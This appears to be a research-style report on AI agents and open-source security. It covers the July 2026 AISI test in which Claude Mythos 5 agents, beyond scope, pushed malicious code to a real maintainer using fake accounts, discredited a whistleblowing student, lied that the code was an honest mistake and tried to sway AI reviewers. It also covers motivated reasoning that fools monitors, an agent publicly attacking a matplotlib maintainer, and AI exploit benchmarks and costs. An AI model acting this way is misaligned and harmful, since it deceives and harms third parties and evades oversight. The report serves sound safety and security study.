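The strongest evidence of an AI agent attacking an open-source project by itself comes from the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and they knew that nobody had told it to attack the project. After most real intrusions, investigators see only what the attacker did and have to infer whether a person or a program chose each step.

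### The July 2026 test

Each agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI tested seven models on a new network and an older one to compare the two networks. It later counted a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, across 10 of the 122 runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports how many runs of the company's model Claude Mythos 5 were affected. The breakdown below combines that number with AISI's figures.

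| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. The number of actions is less informative because a single agent took most of them during one long effort.

That agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. Deutscher explains in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026) that it then noticed that a server in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub. It planned to get malicious code into a project there so that the server would download it. The project it chose belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. The agent hadn't properly checked that the server used this project, according to XenoSpectrum's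 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The agent proposed a malicious change and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent tried to discredit Demir from another account. XenoSpectrum reports that it also called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again while pretending to fix it.

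The maintainer refused the change. The agent was still applying pressure when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, which ended the run. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. They caught it through general network monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

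### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a closed environment. It had also disabled the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. No one had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in this way. AISI had previously thought such instructions unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

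Some of the tasks were also faulty, and an agent could not complete them without disobeying its instructions, which put off limits a part of the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of the 10 runs where it received these instructions. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it also found unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The faulty tasks probably made such behaviour more common without being its only cause.

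These conditions make the incident poor evidence of how the same models behave for ordinary customers. They matter less for judging the threat from attackers, who would also give an agent internet access and would remove its safeguards if they could.

### Whether the agent knew the maintainer was real

The agent's notes called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the agent believed this, it made a factual mistake, and clearer information should have stopped it. In August, AISI described the evidence on this question as mixed.

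Two months later, AISI researchers published experiments designed to settle the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

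With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly forbidding an attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model continued the attack even when it could state the truth if asked, so a mistaken belief is not enough to explain what it did. The explicit prohibition changed its behaviour far more than the evidence of harm did. That is somewhat encouraging for people who write instructions for agents, but the prohibition still failed 12% of the time, which is too often to rely on it.

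The same gap between answers and actions appeared in other models. Of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared this way, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Mythos 5 also argued badly, always in favour of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Many human developers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model.

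Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the model continue its task. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain these errors, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. In many other cases the models gave no argument at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit thought about real-world harm.

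Anthropic's researchers propose a different explanation, which they call "momentum". In a passage that Deutscher quotes, they suggest that the agent's notes and earlier actions made it seem that somebody had already approved what it was doing. Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it claimed that the maintainer was simulated, although it had learned nothing to support the claim. XenoSpectrum adds that models which recognised the harm early attacked less, and that models almost never stopped once they had begun to attack.

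The two explanations could both be true, because bad arguments may keep an agent on a course it has already taken. The evidence for both is largely what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to review the records.

Many companies monitor their agents with a second AI system that reads the agents' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that an agent's motivated reasoning can mislead such a monitor, because a monitor that accepts that the target is simulated has no reason to raise an alarm.

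### Whether other models do the same

To find out how widespread the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which started the model with notes on earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often the model attacked someone outside the challenge, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. The table shows how often each model got as far as trying to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main reason for not trying that appeared in its reasoning.

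| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
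| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's releases after Mythos 5 almost stopped making these attacks, while the rate rose with each successive OpenAI model.

Anthropic suggests that better training may explain part of its models' improvement. AISI is more cautious, because the newer Anthropic models also flagged much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has identified a possible test may behave differently on a real project, so the fall from 60% to nearly zero could considerably overstate the improvement.

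In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if the targets seemed real. Even with fake targets, though, the attacks were outside its instructions.

Even the two zeros in the table are only mildly reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model could overcome and an easier target might not have. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for holding back, but it often suspected that it was being tested.

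Other incidents like the one in July have occurred this year, and Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests.

### Agents outside the laboratory

The account hackerbot-claw exploited weaknesses in the build pipelines of several open-source projects in February and March 2026. One was Trivy, the security scanner that other attackers used a few weeks later to reach LiteLLM. The projects were real targets from the start, not part of a model test.

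The evidence that an AI agent acted autonomously is weaker here than in the AISI incident. The account's profile called it an autonomous AI agent, but a person running an ordinary script might write that for publicity or to mislead investigators. The break-ins don't prove autonomy either, since the Shai-Hulud worms got into hundreds of packages by following fixed instructions.

Better evidence would be a sensible change of approach after an unexpected failure, or records from the model provider. An agent may well have done most of the work, but it is harder to tell how closely a person directed it and whether that person picked the targets.

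Published counts of the account's successful intrusions also conflict. They depend on what qualifies as a success. An intruder can run code in a project's pipeline without obtaining a useful credential, or obtain a credential without changing anything that users install. The disagreement affects how much damage to attribute to the account but has little bearing on whether it was autonomous.

Some agents try to contribute to projects rather than break into them. Anthropic describes an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw and proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

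Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the rejected code was malicious, but the agent still harmed a volunteer. The case shows that an agent can pressure a maintainer outside a test. In July, Mythos 5 also responded to a refusal by pressuring people, though its aim was to get malicious code accepted.

An agent that quietly builds up a record of useful contributions is harder to judge. Its owner may want to help, advertise a product or gain a reputation. The first patch from Jia Tan, the attacker in the xz case, was also harmless, so maintainers cannot tell from a clean record whether a contributor is honest or is an attacker who is still waiting. It would also be wrong to assume that every such agent is part of an attack.

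Reports of AI use by criminal and state groups, such as Amazon's August 2026 account of North Korean activity, are the weakest evidence that AI agents acted autonomously. An outside company usually sees only part of an operation and cannot tell how many of the decisions people made. A group can also use AI heavily, for instance to write messages or imitate a face on a video call, while people make all the important decisions, and this report classes such attacks as AI-assisted.

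### Whether AI makes false contributors cheap

The attack on xz took more than two years of skilled work. Many people worry that AI agents could do such work for almost nothing, so that an attacker could try to win the trust of hundreds of maintainers at once. Such attacks would succeed on that scale only if a lack of human time has limited them so far, agents can keep up credible identities for months or years, and reviewers fail to notice the harmful code when it arrives.

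**Human time.** Suppose an attacker has H hours of skilled labour, each campaign needs h hours, and each succeeds with probability p. The expected number of successes is

(H ÷ h) × p.

Agents could be much worse than people at earning trust and still increase the overall threat, because attackers could run many more campaigns. In a hypothetical example, a group with 10,000 hours can run ten campaigns of 1,000 hours each. If one in ten succeeds, it can expect one success. If agents cut the human work to 20 hours per campaign but only one in a hundred succeeds, the group can run 500 campaigns and expect five successes.

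The formula overstates the attacker's chance of success because it treats the campaigns as independent. Hundreds of false contributors run by the same agents would probably share habits, so discovering one could expose many others. Agents also reduce the labour involved, but an account with a two-year history still takes two years to create, although an attacker can wait for 500 accounts to age as easily as for one.

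Labour wasn't always the main obstacle, either. The attacker who took over event-stream needed an email and a few harmless improvements, which almost any programmer could have managed in 2018. If such campaigns already took so little work, either something else kept them rare or most of them remain undiscovered. Perhaps few people with the necessary skill wanted to commit the crime, or few saw a way to profit from it. Reducing the work should make the most difference at projects like xz, where a newcomer has to prove himself for a long time.

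**Credible identities.** None of this year's cases shows an agent keeping up a false identity for months. The agent in the July test operated for a few days at most. It asked a stranger to accept malicious code without first earning any trust, and its attempts to explain the code away failed. MJ Rathbun's public attack on a maintainer was even less like Jia Tan's patient approach.

These are weak reasons to think agents can't do it. The July agent was trying to solve one challenge with a limited budget, so it had no reason to spend months being helpful. An attacker who wanted an agent to contribute patiently would instruct it to do so.

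AISI also found an early sign that one agent can take over where another stopped. In the July test, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. A campaign lasting years would need a handover like this, because no single run lasts that long.

In July the maintainer refused the malicious change, which is evidence that reviewers can notice such changes. But AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

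The way the refusal came about supports both points. An outsider who could recognise malware looked at the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer. A maintainer who works alone can't count on such a volunteer for every change.

According to the security group Red Sky Alliance, GitHub also gave the reviewer a chance to catch the code, because it holds back the automatic checks on a first-time contributor's proposed change until a maintainer approves them. But the hold only gives a person time to look, and it doesn't apply to someone whose earlier changes a project has already accepted.

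Even a good reviewer may also fail to stop an attacker who makes many attempts. If reviewers catch 95% of malicious changes and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of getting at least one change through (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Agents make it much easier to submit that many changes, whether to one project or to 14 different ones.

Having AI review the code would not automatically solve this. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs from the July test, and that in five of them the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to influence the verdict.

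A more serious limitation is that the malicious code in the July incident came from a newcomer, whom maintainers have every reason to check. An attacker who has first earned the maintainers' trust submits code as a colleague, and may be able to approve it without asking anyone, as happened at xz and event-stream. The maintainer's refusal in July is good evidence that careful people can stop a pushy stranger, but hardly any evidence that they can stop someone like Jia Tan.

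AI probably makes the early stage of such a campaign much easier, because that stage consists mostly of writing useful code and polite messages. There is no proof yet that agents can finish one. None of the cases above provides it, because the July agent never earned any trust and hackerbot-claw did not need any.

Maintainers may be worse off even if no such campaign ever succeeds. Months of useful work used to be fairly good evidence of good faith, because few people would do that much work just to deceive someone. If an agent can produce the same record for a few dollars, the record becomes much weaker evidence. Honest newcomers will then find it harder to earn trust, which is a problem because many critical packages already depend on one tired person who needs a successor.

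## How well AI finds and exploits flaws in widely used code

An attacker can exploit a latent flaw without stealing a password or earning a maintainer's trust, because the flaw is already in code that people have installed. Finding such flaws and writing exploits for them used to take rare skill. AI models can now do much of this work, even on code that experts had examined for decades.

### Four abilities and how to test them

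An attacker first has to find a flaw, usually by reading the code or running it on strange inputs. Code that looks wrong is often harmless, so the attacker then has to show that the flaw is real, for instance by making the program crash. Turning the flaw into a working attack, known as an exploit, is usually much harder, because the attacker has to gain control of the program despite the protections around it. One exploit rarely gives attackers everything they want, so they have to use it as part of a larger intrusion to get from the first machine to the valuable ones.

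AI models have improved at these four jobs at different rates, which affects whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Defenders mainly need to find and confirm flaws, while attackers also need working exploits.

| Ability | Example of a test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Searches of real projects | Locate a flaw that nobody has reported |
| Showing that it is real | CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of one of its old flaws |
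| Turning it into an attack | ExploitBench | Gain as much control as possible from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine |
| Using it in an intrusion | AISI's cyber ranges | Take over a simulated network |

A review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), describes the limits of many such tests. CyberGym and ExploitBench both give the model information about the flaw, so a high score is not evidence that it could have found the flaw unaided. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them can lead to full control, so even a perfect model would score about 65%.

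Searching real projects for unknown flaws avoids one common problem with tests, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these projects, so researchers can count the ones a model found but not the ones it missed.

### Mythos Preview on long-used code

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested the model on open-source projects. The researchers gave it a program and its source code in an isolated environment, with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked each report and filtered out trivial problems.

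One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an outsider crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the full search is the fairer measure.

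The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that many researchers had tested for crashes by feeding it large numbers of random files. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. The model found another flaw, in software that runs virtual machines, but failed to write a working exploit for it.

Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws at the time, so Anthropic couldn't publish details of the rest, and outsiders couldn't check most of the reported flaws. Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of some findings so it can later prove it had them in April.

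Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Languages such as C allow these errors, and a standard testing tool can confirm them automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

Most packages on npm and PyPI are written in JavaScript or Python, which prevent most memory errors. Serious flaws in these packages are more often logic errors, such as a missing check on who is making a request, and no tool confirms these as reliably as memory errors. The April results therefore apply most directly to older C libraries that other software depends on, such as OpenSSL or xz. They probably apply to npm and PyPI packages to some extent, since Anthropic had already found serious flaws in web applications with Opus 4.6.

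### A clear jump in exploitation, a less clear one in finding

Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. It separately tested whether the models could turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits.

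| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2, from several hundred attempts | 181 |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many less serious crashes but about 90 times as many Firefox exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to write exploits, because it could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

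Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several tests.

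Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at published vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 major organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of this increase may be due to spending rather than a leap in the model's ability. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use through Project Glasswing, its programme to secure important software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

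The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If the models saw only the relevant piece of code, this is weaker evidence that they could find the flaws on their own, because most of the work in a real search is working out where to look.

Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws in practice, and that its main advantages may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Anthropic's crash counts suggest that it is also somewhat better at finding flaws, because they compare the models over the same number of runs. But several crashes can have the same cause, and the same number of runs may cost more with one model than with another.

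Fewer false alarms would still help a volunteer maintainer a lot, because if ten reports arrive and only one is real, the maintainer has to investigate all ten.

The seven-month lead describes the situation in June, and newer models have since moved well past it. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so that test can no longer show whether later models are better. The security company Irregular uses harder tasks on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". (Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so difficulty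 for people and difficulty for models evidently differ.)

### From one flaw to a whole network

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent starts with some access and must reach a goal by itself. The first important one, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with weak defences. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

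| When AISI reported | Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

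The May results come from an AISI post quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the April version of the model had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones that spring, so two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other. AISI saw the ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

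AISI planted weaknesses in both of these ranges for an attacker to find. Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has no planted weaknesses, so the models had to discover their own way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they received only a goal and did original research to get past the protected services. They developed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

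GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. (The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is presumably the time of a faster run.)

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. A mistake in the network setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September onwards.

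In other ways, the test may have been harder than a real attack. The simulated company had no employees to deceive and no neglected old systems, both of which real intruders often exploit. AISI also expects that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The test shows that these models can work out a long attack on a fairly strong network by themselves, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed against active defenders.

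This last ability matters most for packages whose publishing credentials are kept inside a company, as LiteLLM's were, and much less for a package that one volunteer publishes from a laptop, because the attacker has no network to cross.

### Why shared code is worth searching

Breaking into a company's network gives an attacker one victim. A flaw in a shared package may work against everyone who uses the package, so the attacker pays for the search once and can spread the cost:

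cost per victim = (S + E) ÷ N + v,

where S is the cost of finding the flaw, E is the cost of writing the exploit, N is the number of victims it works on, and v is the extra cost of attacking each one.

Anthropic reported that its OpenBSD search cost up to $20,000 and that Mythos Preview turned already known flaws in Linux into a working exploit for under $2,000. If an attacker could find and exploit a flaw in a shared package for the same $22,000 in total, the fixed cost per victim would be $220 for 100 victims and $2.20 for 10,000. Ignoring v, the cost per victim would be lower than the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for one simulated network if there were at least 131 victims. These figures come from different tasks, and the OpenBSD flaw only allowed a crash, so the calculation is an illustration and doesn't predict an attacker's actual costs.

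Cheaper searches also make smaller packages worth attacking. If each victim brings in $50 more than it costs to attack, an attacker who spends $22,000 on the search needs 440 victims to break even. If skilled people did the same work for $500,000, the attacker would need 10,000. Many packages that were once too obscure to justify the cost of a search may now be worth searching. Florian Roth makes a related point, that AI agents can examine everybody closely.

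The number of targets, N, is usually far smaller than a package's number of users, because few dependents can call the flawed code. If that share were 1.2% for applications, as Mir and colleagues report for Java packages, a package with 100,000 users would offer about 1,200 targets. In the example, the search would then cost about $18 per target, which is still easily worthwhile.

Defenders also benefit from shared code, because one audit of a package can protect all of its users, whether a company, a charity or the maintainer pays for it. But each user then has to install the fix, so that work still grows with the number of users.

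### Whether defenders can get there first

Open-source maintainers can't hide their code from attackers, but they can use AI to search it for flaws first. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the optimistic case. When only scarce human experts could find certain flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for one, while defenders had to find them all. That advantage shrinks if a machine can find the same flaws cheaply. Mozilla also argues that people design software like Firefox in parts they can understand, so its flaws are finite and defenders can eventually find them all.

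Two heavily audited projects show what happens when new models search the same code again.

Mozilla first searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one release. Two releases later, it fixed 271 more after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview, so the first search had clearly not found all the flaws. Mozilla doesn't say how much effort went into each search, so some of the twelvefold increase may come from looking harder or at more of the code.

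*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes a quite different experience with curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Over the previous eight to ten months, several AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then examined 178,000 lines of code and reported five vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others concerned limits already described in curl's documentation, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty lesser bugs, nearly all real.

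Stenberg calls the excitement about the model mostly marketing, although he says the same report made curl better. He also says AI tools in general find far more flaws than older tools did. He thinks flaws are getting harder to find as the project fixes the easy ones. But new reports from outside researchers kept arriving while he was writing, and he concluded, "We have not reached the end of this yet."

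Curl is small, unusually well tested, and had been through several AI audits, while Firefox is much larger and had been through fewer. This suggests that repeated audits of the same code do find fewer new flaws, but only after several rounds. A project's reputation for careful testing also seems to be a poor guide to how many flaws remain, given that OpenBSD and FFmpeg had excellent reputations. Gooding also reports that GPT-6 Astra found new exploitable flaws in browser and operating system targets months after the April audits, so code of this kind still has some.

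Even after a good audit, an attacker has decent odds of finding a flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a package has 20 flaws, and the defenders have an 80% chance of finding each one, while an attacker has a 50% chance. If all these outcomes are independent, there is a 10% chance that the defenders miss a given flaw and the attacker finds it. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 flaws is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

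In practice, attackers' and defenders' searches are correlated, which helps defenders. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws first, and an attacker with a weaker model may find nothing that defenders haven't already fixed. But the overlap won't be complete, because each run of a model can take a different path. In the OpenBSD search, finding the worst flaw took about a thousand runs.

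The supply of flaws is also finite only if the code stays the same. Suppose a project adds two new flaws a month, and audits remove a tenth of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws will settle at 20, where audits remove two a month, as many as are added. More years of auditing at the same rate won't reduce that number, but doubling the share that audits remove will halve it, as will halving the number of new flaws. Curl now uses AI to review proposed changes before accepting them, which can keep new flaws out of the code. Mozilla acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws could multiply as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

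Unlike Firefox and curl, most packages may never have had an AI audit. Stenberg expects any project that hasn't used these tools to find a huge number of problems when it does, and attackers can start searching those projects today. For these projects, whether defenders or attackers search them first matters more than whether the flaws eventually run out.

Finding flaws first is not enough to protect users either. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla, but only on the assumption that defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that much real harm comes from flaws that are already public but not yet fixed on every machine. The $2,000 Linux exploit started from public records of such flaws and took less than a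 day. So even when defenders find a flaw first, once they publish the fix, they need to get it onto users' machines before attackers exploit the flaw.

### How long restricted access helps

Developers can give defenders a head start by limiting who uses their strongest models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. It has since reorganised Project Glasswing into three tiers, for which security teams can apply (Anthropic, 2026). But restriction also disadvantages small projects. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview and waited weeks, until somebody else ran the scan for him.

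Developers can also release a model widely with safeguards that block harmful requests. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. According to Gooding, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and security controls in response. AISI disabled the safeguards for its range tests, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results, though an attacker who bypassed the safeguards might.

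Monitoring users and cancelling their accounts doesn't work once a similar model is available with open weights, because anyone can download that model and run it on their own machines. The Decoder reports that one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused to help with a security task but complied when testers asked again.

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests of hacking ability. The gap later narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder. AISI warns that this comparison covers progress only up to February 2026 and doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

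As a very rough estimate, if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, closed models on the trend would have reached its level in November 2026, and open-weight models four months later, in about March 2027. Epoch AI's full interval gives a range from November 2026 to September 2027. These dates would move if the gap changed. Epoch AI's index mostly covers exploitation, so open models may be able to find flaws well before they can exploit them as skilfully.

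Tests of models alone may also overstate how much time remains. The consultancy Booz Allen gave Claude Mythos 80 points in a simulated intrusion and the best-placed open-weight model, Kimi K3, 38, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But the ranking no longer held when Booz Allen paired Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th of 18, with inexpensive attack software. An attacker may not need to wait for a better open model if better software around an existing one is enough.

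## Auditing critical packages with AI, from finding to installed fix

AI models can now search a package for latent flaws quickly and cheaply, but users are no safer until they run corrected code. Someone first has to confirm that a reported flaw is real and tell the maintainer privately. The maintainer then has to write a patch and release it, and everyone downstream has to install that release. In 2026, finding flaws became much faster than the later steps, and long queues formed.

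### Finding and patching in a competition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source C and Java projects without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they could also count the ones the systems missed.

The final, in August 2025, covered 54 million lines of code and 70 planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average. These are the teams' combined results. A flaw counts as found if any team found it, and a single system would have done worse.

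DARPA has also published higher figures: 86% found and 68% patched. These are consistent with 54 flaws found and 43 patched out of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%. The systems had clearly improved since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%.

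DARPA's average cost of about $152 is per successful task, and demonstrating a flaw and patching it counted as separate tasks. Computing and model use for the whole final cost $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, although that includes the cost of several teams working on the same flaws.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for only 11 of these, all in Java projects, and three of the patches came without a working demonstration of the flaw. Unlike a competitor, a maintainer also has to consider that a patch that removes the flaw and passes the tests might break somebody else's program, and has to look after the new code for years.

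### Where Project Glasswing's findings wait

The most detailed public record of AI auditing outside a competition comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to secure important software. Anthropic searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview and its other models. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce the findings, judge how severe they are and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and defines them in *About this dashboard* (2026).

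| Stage | Total on 2 November 2026 | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | Valid and invalid findings |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also duplicates, and flaws that the maintainer may decide not to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 sent directly without it |
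| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes made after the report, as far as Anthropic knows |
| Installed by users | Unknown | |

About 28,000 of the candidates had not yet been reviewed or sent to a maintainer. Another 4,458 findings had reached maintainers but had no known patch.

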